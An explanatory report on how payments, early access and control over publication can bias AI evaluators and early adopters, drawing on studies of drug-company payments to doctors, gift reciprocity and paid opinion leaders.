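# How AI developers can shape the judgments of early adopters and evaluators

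## How money and access can change an honest person's judgment

Someone has a conflict of interest when they judge something on other people's behalf and stand to gain from a particular verdict. Medical researchers have studied the problem for decades, because drug companies buy lunch for the doctors who decide which drugs patients take, fund their research and pay some of them to lecture. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have formed similar ties. They pay, equip or give early access to many of the people whose opinions shape how others see their products.

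Those people fall into three groups. Early adopters use a new product before most others do, and their colleagues, students or followers listen to their opinions of it. An early adopter who promotes the product in public, whether for a fee, for perks or for nothing, is usually called an evangelist. Evaluators test AI systems and report on their abilities, risks or safeguards. Researchers, many of them at universities, study how the systems behave and how they affect users. One person can belong to more than one group.

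Others rely on early adopters and evaluators because checking an AI system themselves is slow and expensive, and often impossible. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Yet such organisations rarely have the information from the developer that they would need to test it properly in their own setting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists policymakers, investors, insurers and the wider public among those who need reliable assurance from auditors. An early adopter's opinion carries weight with her colleagues because she has used the system and they have not.

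### Four ways a company can affect what they say

Payment is the obvious influence, and it includes fees, shares, travel and gifts such as free subscriptions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) mentions the credits for running models that developers offer to safety researchers, which serve as both money and access.

Access can influence a tester's judgment even when no money changes hands. Testers need access to the model, and sometimes to its inner workings, and the developer decides who gets it and how much. Adan and colleagues, drawing on the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, argue that people who depend on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could end their access, even when nobody censors anything. A developer loses little by dropping one tester, who may lose a whole line of work.

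A company can also control what reaches the public. Its contract with an evaluator may include a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the published report. Or it may publish selectively. If a developer commissions ten tests and releases only the six that go well, the public gets a false picture even though every published report is accurate.

The choice of evaluator can also shape the result. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency would go to another that would give it. They see the same danger in AI, where they say the leading developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what is made public. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the market for independent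 evaluation. But their description agrees with that of Adan and colleagues, who draw on African and international testing projects.

Payment and access can bias a person's judgment. Choosing whom to ask and what to publish can also mislead the public, even when everyone involved is honest.

### Why no bribe is needed

Unlike bribes, most gifts aren't given in exchange for an agreed verdict, but they still influence judgment, partly through reciprocity, the feeling that one ought to return a favour. *Pharmaceutical marketing and patient trust* describes this feeling as a main way drug companies' gifts influence prescribing.

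*You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) isolated the effect of a gift in a laboratory experiment. In each round, one participant acted as a buyer for a client and chose between two producers' products. The buyer earned a fixed wage whatever she chose. The products were lotteries with two equally likely payoffs, so the better one was usually easy to spot. When gifts were impossible, 92% of buyers' choices matched their clients' preferences. In the main version, one producer could first give the buyer a small gift worth two tokens. Neither producer knew yet how good his product would be, so the gift carried no information about quality. The players were anonymous and changed partners every round, so no one could expect a future favour.

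Even when the gift giver's product was clearly worse, almost half of the buyers chose it, against fewer than 10% without gifts. When a producer could have given a gift but didn't, buyers chose his product less than 60% of the time even when it was the better one, down from more than 90%. The buyers knew quite well why they had received the gift, and they were repaying the favour at their clients' expense. When they bought for themselves instead, the effect disappeared in the cases where the giver's product was much worse.

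The participants were students choosing lottery tickets for small sums (740 undergraduates in Munich, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017)). Professionals have reputations to protect and may meet the giver again, which could make the effect stronger or weaker. The experiment does rule out the common defence that gifts work only because they come with useful information.

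Reciprocity can lead someone to favour a giver against her own reading of the facts, while self-serving interpretation changes how she reads them. Jason Dana and George Loewenstein argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2003 that people who stand to gain from a conclusion tend to weigh the evidence in its favour without meaning to, and then sincerely claim to be objective. On that view, asking whether a doctor or an evaluator is honest doesn't help, because honest people do this too.

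Forensic experts' judgments can shift toward the side that hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk scales. Nobody asked them for a particular answer, but those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological experiment. Not every expert showed this bias, and Murrie notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most people in the field try to be objective.

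Working for one side can also bias an expert's argument even when the conclusion stays the same. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) had 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany assess the credibility of an abuse allegation, each on behalf of a randomly assigned client. Their credibility ratings did not differ significantly by client. But those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the allegation than those working for the prosecution side did, and a structured method for comparing rival hypotheses did not remove this difference. The sample was smaller than the planned 206, so the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. An AI evaluator with a similar bias could report an accurate headline score but be skewed in which findings they emphasize.

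### Other people are biased

If bias works this way, people should find it easier to see in others than in themselves. Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 117 residents (doctors in training) at one university hospital programme, and 105 answered. Of these, 61% said that drug companies' promotions and visits had no effect on what they themselves prescribed, but only 16% thought the same was true of other doctors. Thirteen residents thought it improper to accept a conference lunch and eighteen thought it improper to accept a pen, yet all of them had accepted the gift they considered improper.

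The residents came from only one programme, but other studies also found that physicians thought their colleagues were more susceptible than they were. In a later survey, discussed in an American College of Physicians interview (ACP, 2010), about 36% of physicians thought gifts or food affected their own prescribing, and 52% thought their colleagues were susceptible. That gap was narrower than among the residents. *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* reviews 15 studies and reports this belief in all of them.

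A survey like this cannot show whether people underestimate the influence on themselves or overestimate it in others. The researcher whom ACP interviewed thought only the first was true. But Malmendier and Schmidt, who knew what their buyers had done, found that on average the buyers estimated their own behaviour accurately and overestimated the influence on others. Those buyers faced a choice with a fairly clear right answer, and the experimenters rewarded accurate estimates. Doctors choosing between similar drugs and reviewers comparing similar chatbots have neither advantage, so the laboratory result offers little reassurance that they judge themselves accurately. Confidence may also be harmful. *Deep Professionalism* argues that people who feel sure they can resist influence accept gifts more readily.

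The residents also judged gifts more by their price than by their educational value. Professional guidelines similarly prohibited large gifts but expressly allowed pens, note pads and coffee, according to *All Gifts Large and Small* (2003). In the laboratory, tripling the gift reduced the share of cases in which buyers favoured the giver from 68% to 50%. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that buyers had come to expect the larger gift, and that people repay unexpected gifts most generously.

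### Selection and influence

Suppose that reviewers whom a company pays are kinder to its products than reviewers whom it does not. Payment may have changed their minds. That is influence. Or the company may have picked people who liked its products already, which is selection. Most real cases probably contain some of both, and the arithmetic is simple. Call the paid group's approval with payment A, the approval the same people would have given without payment B, and the unpaid group's approval C. Then

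*A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)*

The observed gap between the judgments of paid and unpaid people equals the effect of payment plus the gap that existed before it. We can measure both groups' judgments, but not how the paid group would have judged without the money, because nobody can observe the same people with and without it at the same moment.

In a hypothetical example, an AI company pays 100 of 200 reviewers. Before the payments, 70 of the reviewers it chose to pay already recommended the company's products, compared with 50 of the others. Afterwards, 80 of the paid reviewers recommend its new model, compared with 50 of the unpaid ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If nothing else changed, selection accounts for 20 points of the gap and influence for 10.

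The gap can mislead customers even where it comes from selection. Without payments, 120 of the 200 reviewers, or 60%, would have recommended the model. Among the hundred who were paid, 80% recommend it, so a customer who hears only from them gets a figure that is 20 points too high. The payments account for 10 of those points. The other 10 come from the company's choice of reviewers and would remain if all of them worked for free.

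Random assignment is the surest way to separate influence from selection. When chance decides who gets the payment, or who believes which side hired them, the groups start out alike on average, so any later difference beyond chance is due to influence. This is why the forensic experiment by Murrie and colleagues is so informative. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, looked for selection in the same profession. Among 206 forensic psychologists, 18 would take death-penalty cases from the defence but not the prosecution, and on average they opposed capital punishment more strongly than the 140 who would work for any party. Real courtrooms can therefore have selection on top of the influence measured in the experiment. Random assignment also removes a distortion described in the chapter *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* in *Causal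 Inference: The Mixtape*. The people who receive a treatment may respond to it unusually strongly, and then the effect on them overstates the effect it would have on everybody.

Companies seldom choose at random whom to pay, so researchers often compare the same person at different times. Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023) could do this in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* because US payments to doctors are public record. They studied denosumab, a bone drug, in prostate cancer patients for whom guidelines do not recommend it. Of the patients whose cancer doctor had taken money from the drug's maker in the past year, 49.5% got the drug, compared with 31.4% of the others, a gap of 18 percentage points. When the researchers compared the same doctor's patients at times with and without a recent payment, the gap shrank to 7.4 points.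 For another class of drugs, the same method shrank the gap from 5.5 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In one raw comparison, paid doctors used expensive branded drugs 4.8 percentage points less often than unpaid doctors, the opposite of what we would expect if payments encouraged their use. The difference disappeared when the same doctors were compared with and without payments. Mitchell and colleagues suspect the raw difference arose because large academic hospitals attract payments and also switch early to cheaper versions of the drugs.

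Comparing people with themselves can miss lasting influence. If earlier payments had permanently won a doctor over, she would prescribe the drug as often in unpaid years as in paid ones, and researchers using this method would attribute her habit to her character. The 7.4 points may therefore understate the total influence. They could also overstate it if something else, such as a growing interest in the drug, led to both the payments and the prescriptions. A sudden rule change can help researchers address these problems if they can also follow a similar group it did not affect. A single survey of paid and unpaid people cannot separate selection from influence.

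### Disclosure rules and firewalls

A disclosure rule requires people to reveal a tie but lets them keep it. A firewall prevents the interested party from controlling some part of the evaluation, such as choosing the evaluator, paying them or editing their work.

Disclosure can help an audience discount what it hears, but the audience can't tell from it how much to discount, since a "paid partnership" label looks the same whether the 30 points are all selection or all influence. Disclosure also may not change how the person with the tie behaves. Malmendier and Schmidt told clients about the gift and the choice that followed, and the buyers knew this but behaved much as before. However, the clients in that experiment had to accept the buyer's choice, whereas someone reading a review can look for another review.

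Firewalls come in several kinds:

- Recusal keeps a person with a stake out of the evaluation.
- A payment firewall routes the company's money through a fund that it does not control, so that the evaluator owes the company nothing.
- An assignment firewall has a third party pick the evaluator.
- A publication firewall denies the company any power to suppress or rewrite findings.
- A ban on side services stops evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess.

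Proposals differ on how strictly to limit shareholdings. Kalkar and colleagues would recuse anyone who holds shares in the company under test, or whose immediate family does. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar only lead auditors from holding shares directly and have everyone else disclose theirs, a concession to the present state of the field.

An evaluator paid from a neutral fund still depends on the developer for access to the model. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that the evaluator specify what access it needs and a supervising body check that the request is proportionate. If the company objects, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

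## Meals, fees and what American doctors prescribe

Drug companies aim most of their marketing at doctors. The usual method is detailing, in which a sales representative visits the practice, often brings lunch, and talks about a drug. Companies also pay for lectures, consulting, conference travel and research. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) cites an estimate that companies spent $23 billion on marketing to US doctors in 2012, including free samples and sponsored meetings.

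Between 2013 and 2022, drug and device companies paid about $12 billion to more than 800,000 American physicians, or 57% of the profession, according to the Lown Institute's *More than half of doctors receive industry payments, with some making millions*. That total excludes research grants. The median payment was $48, but some doctors received millions. Companies have little reason to court doctors who rarely prescribe, and the share who are paid is higher among active prescribers. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications by advanced practice* reports that 73.7% of physicians who prescribed under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, took at least one payment between 2016 and 2022. For 2025, companies reported $3.92 billion in payments unrelated to research and another $9.50 billion for research, according to PALTmed's *CMS publishes program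 year 2025 Open Payments data* (2026).

Meals are far more common than fees. Of the cancer-drug payments that Carey and colleagues linked to doctors, 97% were for meals and 90% were below $35. *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2024) studied about 12,250 heart specialists in 2011 and 2012. Roughly two-thirds accepted a meal from the maker of Lipitor or the maker of Crestor, two cholesterol-lowering drugs, while fewer than 3% took money for travel, speaking or consulting. The companies spent about $50 to $80 a year on food for each doctor, compared with more than $1,500 on representatives' visits.

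Fees and trips are rarer but can be worth much more. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a review of earlier research, describes doctors who attended a company's all-expenses-paid symposium in a holiday destination. Afterwards they prescribed two of the company's drugs about three times as often as before, but still insisted that the trip had not affected them.

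### How researchers link lunches to prescriptions

Since August 2013, a disclosure law has required companies to report their payments to doctors in Open Payments, a public federal database. Each entry gives the doctor's name and address, the type of payment and the drug the company was promoting. Medicare separately records which drugs each doctor prescribes, under the doctor's unique identification number. Researchers use the name and address to find that number, and can then compare the payments a doctor received in connection with a drug with her prescriptions for it.

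*Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing Costs* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) used this method on 725,169 prescribers, linking their payment records to their Medicare prescribing records. The method doesn't rely on doctors to report whether a lunch affected them, which matters because doctors tend to think that lunches influence their colleagues but not themselves. But Medicare data leave out most younger patients, and payment records don't include what the representative said over lunch.

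### One meal, four drugs

In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) used these records to study the effect of a single meal. Their sample consisted of 279,669 physicians who had written more than 20 Medicare prescriptions in one of four drug classes, according to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe Certain*. In each class, the researchers identified doctors who had accepted a meal promoting the most-prescribed brand-name drug. They then compared how often doctors who had accepted one such meal and doctors who had accepted none chose that drug over its alternatives, adjusting for differences such as specialty, region and prescribing volume.

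They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds here are a doctor's prescriptions for the promoted drug divided by her prescriptions for the alternatives, and a ratio of 1 would mean that doctors with and without a meal prescribed alike. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs* gives these figures:

| Promoted drug and maker | Alternatives | Odds ratio after one meal (95% confidence interval) |
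|---|---|---|
| Crestor (AstraZeneca) | Other statins, which lower cholesterol | 1.18 (1.17–1.18) |
| Benicar (Daiichi Sankyo) | Other blood-pressure drugs of two related types | 1.52 (1.51–1.53) |
| Bystolic (Forest Laboratories) | Other beta-blockers, for the heart and blood pressure | 1.70 (1.69–1.72) |
| Pristiq (Pfizer) | Other antidepressants of two related types | 2.18 (2.13–2.23) |

An odds ratio can make a change in prescribing seem larger than it is. If doctors without a meal chose a drug 10% of the time, a ratio of 1.18 would correspond to 11.6% among doctors with one. If they chose it only 1% of the time, even a ratio of 2.18 would raise the share to just 2.2%. Across millions of prescriptions, such changes would still bring in many times what the meals cost.

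Doctors who accepted more meals, or meals costing more than $20, generally prescribed the promoted drugs at even higher rates. Pristiq was an exception, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals linked to increased prescribing of promoted medications* (2016).

The confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is large, but a large sample does not remove selection bias. The dates make this problem worse. The meals took place between August and December 2013, but the prescriptions came from the whole of that year, as Healio (2016) notes. A lunch in October cannot have caused a prescription the previous March. DeJong and colleagues described their result as an association, not as cause and effect.

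### What 36 studies agree on

Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence up to September 2020 in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* They found 36 studies containing 101 separate analyses. In 89 of those analyses, doctors who took payments prescribed more of the paying company's drugs, prescribed more branded drugs or had higher prescribing costs. Thirty studies found this in every analysis, and the other six had mixed results.

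The findings of the 36 studies are unusually consistent, but a shared flaw could make them all wrong. The reviewers judged 21 of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Carey and colleagues point out that more than half did not account for companies targeting doctors who already prescribe a lot. Journals may also have been more willing to publish positive findings.

Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless thought that the payments probably caused some of the prescribing, for two reasons. The first was a dose-response relationship. All 25 studies that looked for one found that doctors who received more also prescribed more. We would expect this if payments influence prescribing, and it is harder to explain by a simple difference between doctors who take industry money and doctors who refuse it. But companies could produce the same pattern by spending the most on doctors who already prescribe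 their drugs most.

The reviewers' other reason was timing, which nine studies examined. If a doctor prescribes more of a drug after she is paid, her long-standing liking for it cannot explain the increase, though a new interest in it could. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020) reports that the reviewers were confident enough to call for an end to personal payments.

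Newer studies of this kind have found similar results. A team led by Joseph Ross of Yale looked at 7,401 neurologists who prescribed multiple sclerosis drugs between 2015 and 2019. Nearly 80% had taken industry money, according to AJMC (2025). *Pharma Payments Might Influence MS Drug Prescriptions, Researchers Argue* (2025) reports that those who had were more likely to prescribe the paying company's drugs, especially if the payments were large, sustained and recent. Another study with the same design adds little, because selection could explain its results just as well.

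### The same doctor before and after a payment

Carey, Lieber and Miller addressed selection in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (2021). Part D is the branch of Medicare that pays for drugs patients take at home. They compared each doctor's monthly prescribing of each drug before and after a payment. Paid and unpaid doctors had followed similar prescribing trends until the payment, and then the paid doctors began to prescribe more of the drug.

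They also checked whether the doctors were moving to better drugs. In three major drug classes for which they collected data on effectiveness, paid doctors moved to slightly worse ones, though the difference was probably too small to matter to patients. But when five major drugs lost their patents, doctors the makers had paid switched patients to cheap generic versions as quickly as other doctors did.

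Carey, Daly and Li applied the same approach to 99 cancer drugs that doctors give patients by injection or infusion. Their data covered more than 20,000 doctors and a random fifth of patients in traditional Medicare from 2014 to 2018. Spending on a drug rose by 4% after a payment. The rise began in the month of the payment and faded within a year.

The sudden rise in prescribing after the lunch is good evidence of influence, because a doctor whose interest in the drug was growing on its own would probably have started prescribing it more before the lunch too. The evidence is not conclusive, since a doctor who has just decided to try a drug may agree to see the representative for that reason. But that would have to happen often, and within the same few weeks, to produce the whole effect.

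Medicare reimbursed these drugs at slightly more than their average price, so doctors had a reason to favour expensive ones even without payments from drug companies. That incentive probably does not explain the effect of the payments, because Carey, Lieber and Miller found an effect of similar size for Part D drugs, where doctors have no such incentive.

### Whom the companies choose to feed

Comparing each doctor's prescribing over time measures the effect of one more payment and can miss lasting influence. Grennan and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of a doctor's whole relationship with a drug company, so they needed doctors who had not received meals for reasons unrelated to their prescribing.

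Some academic medical centres limit sales visits to their staff. Sales representatives cover whole regions, so when a large hospital restricts their visits, they have less reason to travel to the area, and independent doctors nearby get fewer meals too. The researchers therefore compared heart specialists in regions with strict hospitals to those in regions with lax ones, after adjusting for many other differences between doctors and places.

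Grennan and colleagues estimate that a relationship that includes meals raises a doctor's prescribing of the promoted drug by about 32% on average. The estimated effect is 54% for the doctors whom the companies fed, while for the others it would have been about 8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A simple comparison of the two groups does not reveal this effect. In 2011 Lipitor and Crestor each had an average share of 3.3% among doctors who had accepted a meal from the drug's maker, and 3.6% among those who had not.

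The simple comparison fails because the companies courted doctors who would otherwise have prescribed less of their drugs. Without meals, the typical doctor in the courted group would have given the promoted drug a share of about 3%, compared with 5% in the other group. Selection usually exaggerates the effect of payments, but here it hid the effect. A company gains little by feeding a doctor who already prescribes its drug whenever she can, so it does better to court lukewarm doctors who are open to persuasion, and its sales staff seem good at finding them. Grennan and colleagues estimate that a meal relationship earned the company about $2,400, after costs, from the typical doctor it chose, and would have lost it about $1,200 on the typical doctor it passed over. If an AI company invited persuadable sceptics to try its models, a simple comparison could miss its influence in the same way,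 because the guests might end up no more enthusiastic than anyone else.

The 32% and 4% estimates measure different things and cover different drugs. Most doctors who accepted a meal from one of these companies in one year accepted another the next, so much of the influence may predate any particular lunch. The 32% estimate also assumes that strict hospitals affect their neighbours' prescribing only by keeping representatives away, which is hard to check. If their staff also persuade nearby colleagues to prefer generics, the method will attribute some of that effect to the meals. However, the two groups of doctors looked alike on most of the characteristics that Grennan and colleagues could measure, once they had adjusted for a few regional differences.

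### Do the meals inform doctors?

The industry argues that promotion educates doctors. Representatives bring news of trial results, side effects and new uses, and a busy doctor may only have time to hear it over lunch. On this view, a doctor who prescribes more after a visit may simply have learned something useful. Malmendier and Schmidt's laboratory experiment showed that gifts can influence decisions without conveying any information, but it could not rule out that drug representatives inform doctors.

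If the defence is right that doctors learn something useful, their patients should do better, but few studies have checked. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a 2017 review, covered 19 studies, 15 of which consistently linked contact with companies to worse or more expensive prescribing. None measured what happened to patients. In one of them, clinicians who had free samples were much less likely to choose the type of blood-pressure drug that guidelines recommended.

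Payments from drug companies could plausibly help cancer patients by keeping doctors informed, since treatments are complicated and US regulators granted nearly 500 cancer-drug approvals in a decade, so even a diligent specialist could miss something. Carey, Daly and Li therefore looked at deaths among the doctors' patients. They found no improvement after payments, and their estimate rules out a fall in one-year mortality of more than 0.74 percentage points, or about 4% of the average rate. Mortality should have fallen slightly even if the drugs were no better, because after a payment doctors began to treat patients who were already less likely to die. Carey told WUSF (2024) that the payments did not seem to move doctors towards drugs that would keep patients alive longer than the alternatives.

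The study followed patients for at most two years, so it could have missed later gains among the healthier ones. A drug can also be worth having because patients tolerate it better, which death records would not show. Even so, this is the most direct test of the defence, and it did not find the benefit that would best justify the extra spending.

Other results also count against it, such as the link between payments and non-recommended use of denosumab. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* covered 667,278 physicians and examined expensive drugs with little apparent advantage, including combination pills whose main benefit may be convenience. Doctors who received payments were more likely to prescribe those drugs too. The study could not separate selection from influence, but it is hard to see what useful information would have led doctors to prescribe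 them.

Statins provide the best argument for letting drug companies buy doctors meals. They prevent heart attacks, and American guidelines at the time implied that 24% more people should have been taking them. Grennan and colleagues estimate that a ban on meals would have cut the use of Lipitor and Crestor by 19% and of all statins by 5%, so some patients got a useful drug because of the meals. But about 42% of the extra branded prescriptions replaced generics, at a time when the brands cost patients about seven times as much.

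Whether the meals helped patients overall depends on how much doctors and patients had been undervaluing statins. If they had been valuing the drugs correctly, the meals did harm, because patients and insurers paid more for drugs they could have done without. Grennan and colleagues calculated that the meals helped patients on balance only if people were undervaluing a month of statins by more than $225. They used a large British trial, which implied that five years of treatment adds about 0.69 years of life if patients never miss a dose. After allowing for missed doses, they estimated that people were undervaluing statins by $368 a month and concluded that the meals did more good than harm.

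That conclusion depends on assigning a dollar value to a year of life, and on American heart patients benefiting roughly as much as those in the trial. The authors calculate that it would still hold if only 61% of them did. But they are comparing meals with no meals. A campaign reminding doctors to prescribe generic statins might have helped the same patients for far less money, and drug companies had little reason to pay for one.

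Whether promotion to doctors helps or harms patients therefore depends on the drug. Companies choose which drugs to promote based on what they can earn, and their representatives can bring lunch to promote a neglected heart drug or a dangerous painkiller. Grennan and colleagues cite Purdue Pharma's marketing of the opioid OxyContin to doctors, which had devastating effects.

Competition does not reliably solve this problem. When every company buys doctors lunch, the influences partly cancel out. Meals had a smaller effect on the statin market than on individual doctors, because Pfizer and AstraZeneca were taking prescriptions from each other. But the makers of generic statins were not buying lunch, so no company was encouraging doctors to prescribe the cheapest option. *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?* (2026) found that a substantial minority of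 cancer doctors take money from every competing manufacturer in a class of drugs they commonly prescribe. It also found some evidence that payments were associated with different prescribing even among these doctors.

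## Paid opinion leaders and the spread of new blood thinners

Most doctors who take money from drug companies receive little more than meals. The large fees go mainly to key opinion leaders, respected practitioners whom a company pays to speak, advise or teach because it expects colleagues to follow their judgment. If colleagues do, the fee also changes what unpaid doctors prescribe. Comparing paid and unpaid doctors misses this effect, called peer spillover, because the influenced colleagues count as unpaid.

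Agha and Zeltzer (2022), in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, measured peer spillover for three new blood thinners. Large payments were worth examining because, between 2014 and 2016, payments above $1,000 were only 3% of industry payments to American physicians but, by Agha and Zeltzer's calculation, nearly 80% of the money.

### How companies find opinion leaders

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld coined the term "opinion leader" after studying how Americans chose a president in 1940. Sismondo (2018) reports in *Possession* that the drug company Pfizer later funded research by Lazarsfeld's student Elihu Katz and others on how doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline. The researchers advised Pfizer to use opinion leaders systematically. Pfizer liked the idea so much that it paid them not to publish in medical journals, which gave it a small head start on its competitors.

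Lawsuits over opioid painkillers have since made some companies' methods public. *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* (Gac, Tavares and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2004 survey by Janssen, the maker of the fentanyl patch Duragesic. Janssen chose 1,000 doctors who prescribed a lot of Duragesic and asked them who influenced their prescribing. The doctors named 886 national opinion leaders, but only a few names came up repeatedly. A later Janssen analysis found that doctors who valued opinion leaders did so more because of events they had attended than because of articles they had read. Companies can also hire one of dozens of firms that specialise in finding opinion leaders, some of which analyse social networks and citations.

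Janssen wanted to know how many doctors listened to each opinion leader, and its staff sorted the leaders into advocates, neutrals and opponents. Cephalon, which sold another fentanyl product, sorted its own into "good eggs" and "bad eggs". Because companies select experts this way, doctors hear mostly from those who already liked the drug.

Opinion leaders also sit on drug companies' advisory boards, where they advise on how to reach their colleagues. At a 2001 meeting of Janssen's board on chronic pain, someone asked whether to discuss Duragesic's potential for abuse, and the board unanimously said no. Three years later, Janssen budgeted $1.3 million for programmes to get advice from its advocates.

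A draft Cephalon sales presentation from 2005 listed peers as the main reason doctors change what they prescribe, and estimated that fewer than 100 opinion leaders influence hundreds of prescribers. Both claims were a sales team's beliefs rather than measurements. Gac and colleagues relied on 15 of the 503 documents in a collection, so their evidence shows what some opioid makers did but not how common it was.

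### Speaker programmes

In a speaker programme, a company pays a doctor to talk to other doctors about its drug, usually over a meal. Sales representatives tend to nominate the speakers. In 2001, a Wyeth representative offered the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat, whom Sismondo quotes, $500 for an hour's lunchtime talk about the antidepressant Effexor, or $750 if he had to drive for an hour. Wyeth would supply the slides and train him in New York. Speakers may not change the slides, and they learn set answers to common questions.

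Doctors trust other doctors more than they trust sales representatives, so a company gains from having a doctor give the talk even when the speaker has so little freedom. A study by the drug company Merck found that meetings led by opinion leaders earned almost twice the return of meetings led by representatives. Kimberly Elliott, a former representative, says companies tracked prescriptions before and after a talk and did not invite speakers back if they had made too little difference.

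Sometimes the company mainly wants the speaker herself to prescribe more of its drug. Another former representative, Shahram Ahari, calls the speaker the main target of these events. A fee can therefore win over the speaker or reach her colleagues, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

American law makes it a crime to pay doctors in order to induce or reward prescriptions that federal health programmes cover. In November 2020 the health department's Inspector General issued a special fraud alert about speaker programmes, reprinted in the Federal Register's *Publication of OIG Special Fraud Alerts* (2022). Drug and device companies had reported paying nearly $2 billion for speaking and similar services over three years. In fraud cases, the government had accused companies of picking heavy prescribers as speakers and requiring a minimum number of prescriptions before paying them. Some companies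 held talks at wineries, in sports stadiums or on fishing trips. In one case, food and alcohol averaged more than $500 a head.

The Inspector General was "skeptical about the educational value" of speaker programmes because investigators had often found talks held in settings unsuited to learning, or given to people with no legitimate reason to attend. Doctors could get the same information from journals, package inserts and independent conferences, which the Inspector General took as a further sign that the fees and meals were often meant, at least in part, to win prescriptions. The alert lists warning signs, such as free alcohol, guests who have heard the talk before and sales staff who help choose the speakers. It does not ban the programmes, since whether a payment is legal depends on its purpose. The alert is based on cases that attracted investigators, so it does not show how an ordinary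 talk affects what the speaker's colleagues prescribe.

### Three new drugs and a map of colleagues

Blood thinners, or anticoagulants, prevent clots. Doctors prescribe them mainly to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and to people with clots in their legs or lungs. For decades the standard drug was warfarin, which is cheap but requires regular blood tests and interacts with many other medicines. Between 2010 and 2012, US regulators approved Pradaxa, Xarelto and Eliquis, which don't require those tests. Trials had shown that they worked about as well as warfarin or better. They cost more than $500 a month, many times the price of warfarin.

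The makers paid doctors $103 million related to these three drugs between 2014 and 2016. About 1.8 million payments were for food or educational materials, and the typical meal cost $13. But two-thirds of the money went to only about 1,000 doctors as fees for speaking, consulting and similar services. A doctor who took fees for one of the drugs received an average of $38,261 over the three years, including meals and travel. Four in five of these doctors were heart specialists.

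To find out who might follow the paid opinion leaders, Agha and Zeltzer counted two doctors as peers if, within a year, both had treated at least 11 of the same Medicare patients within 30 days of each other. An earlier survey supports this definition. Among pairs of doctors who shared nine or more patients, 82% said that one referred patients to the other or gave advice, compared with 19% of pairs who shared only one.

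Doctors who took fees had 62 peers on average, compared with 28 for those who took only meals or travel and 17 for those who took nothing. The companies may have sought out well-connected doctors, or busy ones, who have more peers because they see more patients.

### Before and after a colleague's fee

The researchers followed 166,420 primary care doctors and heart specialists through the twelve quarters from 2014 to 2016. For each doctor and each drug, they counted the patients who filled a prescription in that quarter, using a 40% sample of Medicare drug records. Simplified, their model was

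*patients = doctor's usual level + market trend + group trend + a × own fees + b × peers' fees*

The doctor's usual level is specific to each drug, so her lasting enthusiasm for a drug such as Xarelto does not count as an effect of payments. The market trend captures how fast each specialty was taking up each drug. The group trend accounts for the possibility that doctors who would later receive a fee, or whose peers would, were already on a different path. "Own fees" is the number of quarters in which the doctor has received a fee so far, and "peers' fees" is the same count added up over all her peers. The numbers to estimate are *a*, the direct effect of a fee, and *b*, its effect on each peer. The full model also includes meals and travel, so a peer's own free dinner does not inflate *b*.

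Studying a paid doctor's peers has an advantage over studying the paid doctor. A company may offer her a fee just as she is starting to favor a drug, but it did not choose her peers, so there is less reason to expect their prescribing to change at that time even without the payment.

The peers could still differ from other doctors. Companies might pay enthusiasts whose colleagues are enthusiasts too, or a conference or television campaign might reach everyone in a city at once. Agha and Zeltzer tested several such explanations:

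- They compared doctors only with others in the same hospital region, which removes the effect of local campaigns and conferences. The estimate of *b* hardly changed.
- They matched each doctor who took fees with a similar one in the same region who did not, and compared their peers. The estimate rose slightly.
- They separated close colleagues from distant ones. Peers who shared many patients with the paid doctor responded more than three times as strongly as those who shared fewer.
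- They looked at primary care doctors separately. Almost none of them receive fees, so few could have been prescribing more in the hope of getting one, yet they responded in the same proportion as heart specialists.

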